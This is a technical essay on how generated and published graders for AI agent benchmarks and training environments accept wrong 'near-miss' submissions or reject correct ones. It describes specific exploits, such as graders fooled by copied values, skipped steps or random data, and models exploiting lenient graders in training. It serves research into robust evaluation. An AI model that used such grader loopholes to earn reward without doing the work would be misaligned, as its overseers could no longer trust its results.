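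Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this bias toward action comes from reinforcement learning dominated by tasks that require a change. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without tasks where inaction is correct. Their results with different prompts offer some indirect evidence. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. This fell to 47.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and then fix it, and rose to 88.5% when the prompt also said it could leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix. The model could often recognize that the bug was gone, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when told that this was acceptable. This fits the training explanation, though a model that follows instructions would behave similarly.

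Exempting tasks that need no change from the trivial-submission check could create the opposite problem, since an agent that always stops would pass all of them. Gloaguen and colleagues saw a similar problem in 150 tasks where they had applied an incorrect fix, so the code still needed work. When the prompt allowed the agent to stop, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly made no change in 93.6% of runs, up from 77.3%.

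A pipeline could avoid both problems by generating the same task with two starting states, one finished and one unfinished. The grader would have to pass the untouched container in the finished version and fail it in the unfinished one. An agent that never edits would fail the unfinished version, and one that always edits would risk breaking the finished version.

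## What audits find in graders that pass both checks

The direct way to test the paired rule is to give near-miss solutions to graders that satisfy it. Researchers have done this mostly with published benchmarks, whose graders usually accept a reference solution and reject the untouched starting state. Humans wrote or reviewed most of these graders, so the results are only indirect evidence about generated environments.

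### Building near-misses and checking that they are wrong

Alongside their work on generated graders, Zhang and colleagues tested the official graders of seven benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a reference solution is a list of actions, such as looking up an account and then changing a booking. They made near-misses by removing one action or changing one argument to a neighboring value. They also added harmless actions, such as an extra lookup, to make correct submissions that differ from the reference. They ran every altered solution in a fresh environment.

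One banking task shows how a near-miss can pass a generated grader. A customer asks whether her spending earns a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent has to verify her identity and check her transactions, and a correct run ends with a new card application in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the call that records the identity check. A grader from the OpenCode harness still accepted it, because of a rule that amounts to this:

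```python
if not (verification_in_database or verification_in_dialogue):
    return False
```

The customer had given her date of birth in the conversation, which satisfied the rule even though the database had no record of a check. The same grader passed the complete run and failed an empty one, so a pipeline with the paired rule would keep it.

In terminal tasks the reference is a script, and it is harder to tell whether an altered result is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cut the script short, dropped its last effective line, or damaged one output file, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 such submissions (33%), but most of these were not false accepts. Fifteen had the same effect as the full reference, because the cut had removed only something like a printed message. The researchers reviewed the other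 29 by hand and found that 19 met every requirement.

That leaves 10 wrong submissions that passed, a false-accept rate of about 10% if the 89 rejected submissions were all wrong. On TB-Science, a companion benchmark of scientific tasks, the same review lowers the rate from 32% to 5%. Assuming that every altered solution is wrong can therefore make the false-accept rate look several times higher than it is.

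### How many graders accept a near-miss

The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. Every grader in it accepts the reference, and all reject a no-op except possibly DeepSWE's, for which the paper reports no separate no-op result. The τ²-bench row omits the 24 airline tasks whose reference changes nothing, covered in the previous section.

| Benchmark | Graders tested | Change to the reference | Graders that passed at least one near-miss |
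|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 122 | One action removed or one argument shifted | 33 (27%) |
| DeepSWE | 106 | One block of changes removed from the patch | 36 (34%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | Script cut short or one output file damaged | 6 (18%) |
| TB-Science | 39 | Script cut short or one output file damaged | 3 (8%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 130 | One added line removed from the patch | 0 |

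On τ²-bench, 89 of the 122 graders caught every near-miss. The other 33 caught an average of 53%, so an agent that skipped one required step on those tasks would pass about half the time. Averaged over all 122 tasks, the false-accept rate for near-misses is about 13%. No grader rejected a harmless variant.

DeepSWE consists of long software tasks with hand-written tests, which Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest official graders they examined. Its false-accept figure may be too high, because they count any reference patch with one block removed as incomplete, even though a block can consist of comments or documentation. When they removed single lines instead, 50 tasks had a patch that still passed, and on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation. The figure also depends on the length of the reference patch, since a patch with 20 blocks gives 20 chances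 to find a false accept.

The zero for SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that its tests are strict. Removing a line from a working fix often breaks it outright, and almost any test of the fix will then fail. Agents make subtler mistakes, and many of those pass the tests, as a later part of this section describes.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark where leading agents score below 1% on the hardest tier, reports an audit of its grading code. A language model read about 43,000 lines, covering 82 tasks, and listed 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. Of these, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In another 19, the grader lacked a check that the task requires. The rest were crashes or inconsistent verdicts.

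Zhang and colleagues then built submissions to demonstrate 70 of the faults and confirmed 36, in 27 of the 82 tasks. One grader for a data-processing task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another grader searches the text of an analysis script for five patterns and passes a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers.

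These counts are harder to use than those in the table. The 27 tasks include some with over-strict graders, and the paper doesn't say how many of the graders reject a no-op. The ratio of 91 to 29 also depends on which faults the reading model detected and which of those the refuting model did not refute, so it isn't a ratio of error rates.

MCP-Atlas, the seventh benchmark, uses a language model as its judge, which was too strict more often than too lenient. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

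### Six exploits after three self-tests

APIFlow-Bench is closer to a generated training set, because models wrote its tasks and graders. Before any model attempted a subtask, Wan and colleagues tested its grader three times. The grader had to fail a blank run, pass the reference solution, and fail a run in which they had corrupted the evidence for each check. They call the first two tests "necessary but weak", because many uninformative graders pass both.

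The corrupted run shows that each existing check affects the verdict, but it can't reveal a missing check. In the customer task, the partly lenient grader reads only the header of merged.csv. It rejects a file with a damaged header, so it would pass all three self-tests while still accepting a file with the oldest records.

Each subtask then had to meet the solver threshold described earlier. After all of this, a reviewer attacked the finished grader, looking for wrong answers that it accepted and correct solutions that it rejected. Six attacks worked when the reviewer ran them against the simulated web service:

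| Skill tested | Error | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a rejected request | Too lenient | The agent could copy the graded value from a message without fetching it |
| Reading every page of a list | Too lenient | A summary address also returned the total |
| Carrying results across calls | Too lenient | Guessing one address skipped the whole chain of calls |
| Carrying results across calls | Too lenient | The agent could read a value before the publishing step that should produce it |
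| Repairing a rejected request | Too strict | The grader required status code 200, but a correct request returned 201 |
| Confirming a change | Too strict | The grader required a currency unit that the agent had no way to find |

All four lenient cases let an agent submit the right value without doing the work that was supposed to produce it. The graders would still have rejected a corrupted value, which is probably why the third self-test missed these cases. The two strict graders had accepted their own reference solutions, as had the over-strict one in the customer task.

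Wan and colleagues attribute all six faults to implementation errors, not to the grading design. They fixed each fault and reran its exploit. The count of six doesn't give a fault rate, because one reviewer made a single pass and didn't measure what the attacks covered. The reviewer found no faults in three of the seven skill categories, but those graders may still have exploits.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

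SWE-bench satisfies a version of the paired rule by design, because at least one test in each task must fail before the human fix and pass after it. The submissions here are real attempts by agents, unlike most constructed near-misses.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of these patches failed, so running the existing tests would remove some of the benchmark's leniency.

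They then had GPT-4o-mini write tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the human one. The two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A difference alone doesn't make the agent's patch wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51, usually because the problem report did not specify the intended behavior.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, and that these inflate the agents' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The 11.0% is probably low because it counts none of the unsettled patches as wrong. The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that pass, is about 13% based on their counts, assuming that every failed attempt was wrong.

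Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check. Both patches passed because none of the benchmark's tests used an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

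Other studies report similar or higher figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a tool that writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%).

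That last figure can include correct patches. Before the main evaluation, the tool's developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behavior of the human patch. They revised or removed those tests, but the problem shows that making a test stricter can easily make it reject correct patches.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines 2,821 programs that earned a reward from a lenient test suite in training and then failed a stricter suite. As the reviewers refined their rules, the share of programs they confirmed to be wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Some of the others had failed the stricter suite because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or resource limits. For SWE-bench, the 11% based on reading patches by hand is therefore the safer figure.

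*Probe to Generate* (2026) points out that benchmark pipelines generally reuse developers' tests as they are, without checking how much behavior they cover, which explains why SWE-bench's tests are lenient. In one Django task, a complete fix has to change two functions, one that escapes special characters in web pages and one that handles URLs. The tests check the output of the first function but never run the second, so a patch that leaves the second unchanged still passes.

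### Did the filter cause this leniency?

Together, these audits show that graders can satisfy the paired rule and still pass many near-misses. The evidence on whether the solvability filter made such graders more common is much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues found that newly generated graders are mostly too strict and published ones mostly too lenient. This fits the selection argument, since a solvability filter should favor lenient graders. But the published graders also differ from the new ones in who wrote them, what tasks they cover and how much review they had.

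SWE-bench is the clearest evidence against attributing the pattern to flawed references. Its references are fixes written by the projects' own developers, so nearly all of them should be correct. In the earlier notation, c is close to 1, so flawed references give lenient graders almost no advantage. Yet about one passing patch in nine is wrong. Graders can be this lenient just because developers test the change they have just made and little else.

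Human review can also select for leniency. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall. This removed many over-strict graders, as a solvability filter would, but it relied on people's judgment rather than a flawed reference. A later audit, UTBoost, found that the tests for 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks accepted wrong patches. Benchmark users may add to the imbalance, since they have a reason to complain when their correct solution fails but may never find out that a wrong one passed.

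Zhang and colleagues also filtered the tasks in their audit, excluding 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because the reference failed its tests, produced no verdict or had an environment that would not build. Many of these failures probably came from their own computing setup, but the filter would also have removed any official grader that was too strict for its own reference. Generated graders stayed in the comparison even if they rejected the reference. The Terminal-Bench submissions also included no correct solutions that deliberately took a different approach, so the audit could not have detected strictness toward such solutions. Some of the contrast between strict generated graders and lenient official ones therefore comes from how the study chose its tasks and submissions.

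Published graders can be too strict. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of five computer-use benchmarks in which 15.3% of 150 sampled failures were really successes. That audit did not check any passes, so it doesn't show which kind of error was more common. OpenAI later had experienced engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at least six reviews per task. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that they found tests that required one particular implementation, as well as requirements that the problem report never mentioned.

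Error rates may also be higher during training than the measured rates suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, while a model in training keeps changing its outputs. In one study it cites, a grader without access to a reference rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A model in training might find false accepts that an audit missed, although no one has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

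### The missing before-and-after audit

Researchers would have to measure the same generated graders before and after the filter to find out what it does. No published audit appears to have done this for a complete set of generated agent environments.

Developers usually publish the number of tasks that survive the checks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) starts with 1,200 tasks and keeps 1,119, then 1,106, then 912 after successive checks. These counts would be the same whether the checks discarded the best graders or the worst.

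Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest uses of the paired rule. For each terminal task, Reflection requires the reference script to score 1.0 five times and a script that does nothing to score 0.0 five times. It then removes more tasks using model judges and an agent that tries to cheat, and it removed others after seeing models exploit them in training. Reflection clearly doesn't consider the paired rule sufficient, but its account gives no grader error rates before or after any step.

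The closest comparison measures infeasible tasks rather than lenient graders. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares several methods of generating web environments, using a sample of 120 environments with 720 tasks for each method. It counts the tasks that the pipeline's own check marked as feasible but that both a separate analyzer and a human audit found infeasible. The share was 12.4% for raw environments and 2.3% for the paper's own method, which checks and repairs them. Automatic processing can therefore remove many infeasible tasks, at least in this setting, but the comparison doesn't show whether the graders on the remaining tasks became more or less lenient.

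*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) is closer in design. It describes running generated tests on known correct and known wrong programs, before and after filtering the tests, for a sample of 50 problems. The added tests sometimes removed false accepts as intended, but sometimes rejected many correct programs without catching any more wrong ones. Some test suites were still too strict after filtering. However, these programming problems came with existing tests and checked solutions, which a newly generated environment lacks.

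A filtered set of generated graders need not be lenient. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model proposes counterexamples to mathematical statements, and each statement has its own generated checking program. One of the researchers independently judged 177 proposals that had been through the filtered programs. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid, so only 2 of the 76 wrong proposals in this sample passed. The study doesn't show whether the filter helped, because mathematical conditions are unusually exact and there are no matching figures for the programs before filtering.

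An experiment could settle the question by testing every grader in an unfiltered pool on the same hand-checked near-misses. Researchers would then filter one copy of the pool with the pipeline's own references and another with references known to be correct. If the graders that survived the first filter had a higher average false-accept rate, the difference would measure the effect of the flawed references.

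## Which further checks reduce the bias

In the example of 1,000 environments with c = 0.7, 40.2% of the environments kept by the paired rule had lenient graders. Better references and harder wrong submissions can both lower that share. But when the reference is correct, only a near-miss submission that the grader must reject can remove a lenient grader.

| Change to the example | Accurate graders kept | Partly lenient graders kept | Lenient share |
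|---|---|---|---|
| Paired rule only | 280 | 188 | 40.2% |
| Every reference correct | 400 | 200 | 33.3% |
| Near-misses expose half of the lenient graders | 280 | 94 | 25.1% |
| Near-misses expose nine in ten | 280 | 19 | 6.3% |
| Every reference correct, near-misses expose half | 400 | 100 | 20.0% |

Better references can't push the share of lenient graders below 33.3%, because that was their share among the graders the model wrote. Adding near-misses can push it lower. The table assumes that a near-miss works equally well whether or not the reference is flawed, but in practice that depends on where the near-miss comes from.

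### Requiring plausible wrong submissions to fail

In code, the stricter rule adds one line to the paired rule:

```python
keep = (
    grader(reference_result)
    and not grader(starting_state)
    and not any(grader(wrong) for wrong in near_misses)
)
```

For the customer task, one near-miss is the file with duplicates left in. The partly lenient grader passes this file, so the rule discards that grader. The rule keeps the accurate grader, which fails the file.

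The grader from the repair example, which compares only the customer IDs, also passes this check because it rejects the file with duplicates, where customer 1 appears twice. Only a file that keeps the oldest records exposes the grader's flaw. Each near-miss tests only the requirement it breaks, so a pipeline needs roughly one per requirement.

Peng and colleagues include a version of this idea in the prompt for the model that writes the grader. After drafting a check, the model has to consider whether a lazy student could pass it with an empty file, incorrect data or a hardcoded dummy answer. If so, the check is too weak. The model then has to consider an expert who solves the task differently, and loosen the check if it would fail that expert's work.

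Of the three attacks, only "incorrect data" could be a near-miss, and the prompt lets the model choose its content. The pipeline's check for expected files doesn't enforce the procedure either. Preference training on these environments improved a small model on two benchmarks. For that training, Peng and colleagues compared two attempts per task by the share of checks each passed. A lenient grader can often still rank a good attempt above a poor one, so the improvement is weak evidence that the graders reject near-misses.

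*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* uses more specific wrong submissions and reports a measurement. Its pipeline, Depth, builds each task from three to six segments, which the evaluated agent receives one at a time. A generating agent carries out each segment in a real software environment before writing the solution and the checks. Every segment has a key step, where the usual way of doing the work goes wrong in that environment. The generating agent must write checks that fail if the solution omits this step.

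One task uses the source code of a VPN plugin for Linux. In its fourth segment, the evaluated agent packs the built files into an archive that should work on another machine. The files contain absolute paths to their old location, so the agent must make those paths relative. A grader that only unpacks the archive would pass a submission that skipped this step, even though the plugin would not work.

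After generation, the researchers replayed the reference solutions with the key steps removed. The checks reported a failure in 598 of 604 segments (99.0%), and crashed check scripts did not count as failures. The researchers also removed single events that the instruction asked for, such as a restart, and the checks caught 158 of 165 omissions. These tests can reveal missing checks, whereas the corrupted runs in *APIFlow-Bench* mainly test existing ones.

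However, the key-step rule was an instruction to the generating agent, not a filter. The pipeline accepted a task if the reference solution passed every segment in a fresh container, and the generating agent never received the replay results. Using the replays as a filter would have removed few tasks, since the six failures affect at most six of the 105. Another 13 segments gave no result.

The 99.0% figure also has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much the rule helped. Each near-miss comes from a step the generating agent already knew was important, so a requirement it overlooked would be missing from the solution, the checks and the near-misses.

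### Near-misses that inherit the reference's flaw

Making near-misses by removing or changing part of the reference takes little effort, but it relies on the reference being correct. The next table shows the stricter rule applied to four graders for the customer task. One near-miss leaves the duplicates in, and the other reverses the date comparison in the reference script.

| Grader | Correct reference, duplicates | Correct reference, comparison reversed | Flawed reference, duplicates | Flawed reference, comparison reversed |
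|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | kept | kept | discarded | discarded |
| Compares IDs only | kept | discarded | kept | discarded |
| Partly lenient (header only) | discarded | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Shared mistake | discarded | discarded | kept | kept |

When the reference script is correct, reversing its comparison gives the best result, because only the accurate grader passes the check. With the flawed reference script, the same edit corrects the script, so the pipeline treats the correct file as a near-miss and requires every grader to fail it. The only grader that passes the check is then the one with the same mistake as the script. Using it would train an agent to do the opposite of the instruction, which is a worse problem than the leniency that the stricter check was meant to reduce.

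Near-misses are safer to derive from the instruction. An author who hasn't seen the reference can list the requirements and, for each one, write a submission that breaks it: a file with only one input merged, one with duplicates, one with the oldest records, and one without the email column. This removes the flaw inherited from the reference unless the author misreads the instruction in the same way.

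The setup in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* has less protection against such a misreading because the same model writes the failure cases, the solution, and the grader.

### Raising the chance that the reference is correct

A pipeline can have a second solver produce its own solution and keep the task only if the two results match. Suppose each solution is correct 70% of the time, independently, and two wrong solutions give the same result 20% of the time. The results then match on about 51% of tasks, and 96.5% of the matching results are correct. With references this accurate, the share of lenient graders after the paired rule falls from 40.2% to 34.0%, close to the limit of 33.3%.

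If the two solvers make the same mistakes on the same tasks, they always agree, c stays at 0.7, and the lenient share stays at 40.2%. The audit agent in *ProgAgent* falls between these cases because it makes a real second attempt but runs on the same model as the agent that built the task. A reference from a different model should help more, even if its errors are not fully independent.

Comparing results also requires a rule for when they agree. Two correct merged.csv files can list the customers in different orders, and two correctly configured servers can differ in many files. A rule that is too strict makes the pipeline discard good tasks, while one that is too loose accepts wrong results, as a lenient grader does.

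*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes a way to check generated tests in competitive programming, where many human solutions already exist. For each problem, a language model writes ten programs that generate inputs, and the pipeline samples 15 candidate tests from each. It keeps a test only if the human solutions agree on the output. The expected output then depends on many people's solutions rather than a single reference solution.

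Requiring solutions to agree can also remove useful tests. If one of the human solutions has a hidden bug, the solutions will disagree on the test that exposes it. A pipeline that required complete agreement would discard that test and keep the weaker ones, repeating the solvability filter's bias with several reference solutions instead of one. According to the paper, a new failure can come from an invalid test, a mislabeled solution or an unsuitable problem. Its pipeline therefore also removes solutions that the tests contradict, along with problems that have few correct solutions or many wrong solutions labeled correct. After all the cleaning steps, 2,723 of 12,275 problems (22%) remained.

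Human review is the most direct way to raise c. In *EngiWorld*, domain experts write each instruction, build the reference solution and set the acceptance criteria. A model helps refine the solution and turns the criteria into grader code, and experts review the result before the task enters the benchmark.

In an audit of 96 randomly chosen reference solutions, all passed, but only "after review and repair". The number that passed before repair would have been more useful here, because it would show how often experts and a model produce a solution and a grader that rejects it.

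The audit's procedure is more useful than its pass rate. Before running the grader, the task authors use the requirements to decide which alternative and defective submissions should pass. A second annotator reviews those labels without using the grader's output. If the grader's result differs from a label, the team reviews the specification and reruns the affected checks. A repair loop that stops at the first pass doesn't check the grader against labels set in advance. However, all 42 defective submissions in this audit lacked the required engineering files, so the audit reveals little about how the grader handles near-misses.

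### Freezing the grader during repair

Repair loops can also raise c if the model edits only the solution. In the running example, 120 accurate graders fail flawed references. If a model repairs half of the references that fail, the paired rule keeps 340 accurate graders and 194 partly lenient ones, for a lenient share of 36.3%. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports roughly similar repair rates for wrong outputs. Freezing the grader doesn't fix the 48 flawed references that partly lenient graders already pass, because those references never enter the loop.

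Freezing the grader also preserves its mistakes. Suppose the reference script for the customer task is correct but the grader wrongly expects the oldest records. The script fails, and the only edit that can end the loop is reversing the script's correct comparison. The pipeline then keeps a script and a grader that share the same mistake, whereas the plain filter would have discarded both.

A better rule would allow edits to the grader only when the instruction justifies them. The model proposing an edit would have to identify the check that the instruction doesn't support, and the edited grader would have to reject all the earlier near-misses again. This rule could use the review that Zeng and colleagues applied to grader repairs, which rejects edits that weaken a check without replacing it.

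### Deriving the solution and the grader from one specification

These checks all compare parts that a model or a person wrote separately. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) instead generates the parts from a single formal specification. Its benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, open-source business software for managing orders, stock and invoices.

A domain expert describes a type of business problem, and an engineer writes it as a constraint program, which consists of variables, rules and an objective such as minimum spending. The pipeline then fills in the numbers, and a solver either finds a certified optimal plan or rejects the instance. Fixed code uses the solved program to produce the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the grader.

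In one task, four customers have ordered 32 acoustic panels, and the warehouse holds 27. The company has to buy the other five in time for deliveries due in six to eight days, and its profit margin on newly bought panels must be at least 28.7%. The fastest supplier could deliver five panels within three days, but its price leaves a margin of only 14%. The reference plan buys 11 panels from a cheaper supplier whose minimum order is 11 and whose delivery takes six days.

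Buying five panels from the fastest supplier is a good near-miss because it fills every order on time and breaks only one rule. The grader checks the margin because the same 28.7% appears in the program that produced the instruction. A model writing the grader by hand could easily have left this check out.

This method changes how tasks are selected. Rana and Ivanov discarded 732 sets of numbers to get 300 tasks. They used quick preliminary checks and the solver before any grader ran, so a lenient grader could not help an impossible task survive. In the earlier formula, an environment's chance of surviving no longer depends on its grader's false-accept rate, which makes the selection effect at this step zero.

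The finished graders gave zero to an untouched database and full marks to the reference on all 300 tasks. This check repeats the paired rule, and a partly lenient grader would also pass it. A search for plans that beat the solver gives better evidence. If a grader had lost a constraint, an agent might find a plan that passed the remaining checks and beat the certified optimum. None of the 16,159 agent attempts did so. This test can miss a lost constraint that doesn't affect the objective, and agents that try to follow the instruction have little reason to break a rule even when the grader doesn't check it. The test also doesn't apply to another 24 tasks, which have no objective.

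The specification can still be wrong, as Rana and Ivanov acknowledge. In 28 tasks, the agent has to repair a broken plan, and the objective favors small changes to that plan. Doing nothing changes the plan least, so the objective alone would have rewarded inactivity. Rana and Ivanov had to add a separate rule that gives a score of zero if the broken plan is still in place.

Unlike a shared mistake in an ordinary pipeline, a mistake in the specification leaves the instruction and the grader consistent with each other. If the specification for the customer task called for the oldest record, the generated instruction would too. An agent that followed it would still earn the reward, although the task would not be the one its author wanted. Bugs in the code that translates the specification into the four parts are more harmful, because they can create a mismatch between the grader and the instruction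 in every task at once. One correction then fixes all the tasks. Rana and Ivanov handle defects this way, editing the source and regenerating the tasks.

Most of the work in this method is in the setup. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews, in addition to the engineering work, and produced 29 types of problem. Generating the 300 tasks then took about 11 minutes. But the method works only where a solver can express the whole task and the final database shows whether the agent succeeded. Repairing an unfamiliar program at the command line rarely meets these conditions.

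Depth uses a weaker version of the idea that suits terminal tasks better. Its checks must compute expected values from the running system, and the generating agent may not copy in numbers it saw while solving the task. For the customer task, such a check would compute the latest records from the input files, so it could not inherit the flawed script's output. It should read a clean copy of those files, because an agent could otherwise delete most of the input records and submit a merged.csv shortened to match.

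### How stricter rejection favors over-strict graders

Adding near-misses can remove lenient graders, but not a grader that accepts only the reference. For example, the over-strict grader for the customer task requires one row order, yet it makes no errors under the stricter rule because it passes the correct script and fails the no-op and both near-misses.

Suppose that all references are correct and the paired rule keeps 300 accurate graders, 200 partly lenient ones and 100 over-strict ones, which reject any solution unlike the reference. The over-strict graders are 16.7% of the total. If testing with near-misses then removes every lenient grader, they are 100 of the remaining 400, or 25%. An agent whose solutions are correct but unlike the references would then get no reward on a quarter of the remaining tasks.

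Mislabeled near-misses make this worse because they remove accurate graders. When Zhang and colleagues automatically damaged reference solutions to terminal tasks, at least 34 of the 133 results (26%) still met the requirements. If a pipeline required a grader to reject three submissions made this way, and the mislabeled ones were spread at random, it would keep an accurate grader only about 41% of the time, but it would always keep an over-strict grader that rejected all three.

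A pipeline has to confirm by some means other than the grader that its near-misses are wrong. The segments in Depth offer a partial test because later segments depend on earlier ones. When the researchers removed a key step and then ran the next segment's solution, the next segment's checks also failed in 421 of 500 cases (84.2%). In those cases, the missing step affected more than the check written to detect it. The other 79 cases would need further examination.

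Added tests can also make a grader reject correct programs, as some did in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. Counting only the wrong programs it rejects would not reveal this.

The remedy is to require graders to accept correct alternative solutions. In the customer task, a merged.csv with the rows in reverse order is enough to expose the over-strict grader. If such alternatives exposed 80 of the 100 over-strict graders above, the over-strict share of the remaining graders would fall from 25% to about 6%. *EngiWorld* includes this test for some of its tasks, and its graders accepted 80 solutions made with an alternative simulation program and five alternative designs for lightweight parts. People had labeled these solutions in advance, which matters because a second model's attempt is useful here only if someone knows it is correct.

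If another model's successful attempt is correct, it shows that the grader accepts at least one solution besides the reference. Depth lacks this evidence for 29 of the 90 tasks with results from all six evaluated models, because no attempt succeeded. These tasks may be hard, but over-strict graders would produce the same results.

Loosening a check to admit correct alternatives can make it too lenient again. Depth provides a list comparison that ignores order and repeated items. In the customer task, using it on the customer IDs would correctly accept the rows in any order, but it would also wrongly accept the file with duplicates. After each change to a grader, a pipeline has to rerun it on both the correct alternatives and the near-misses.
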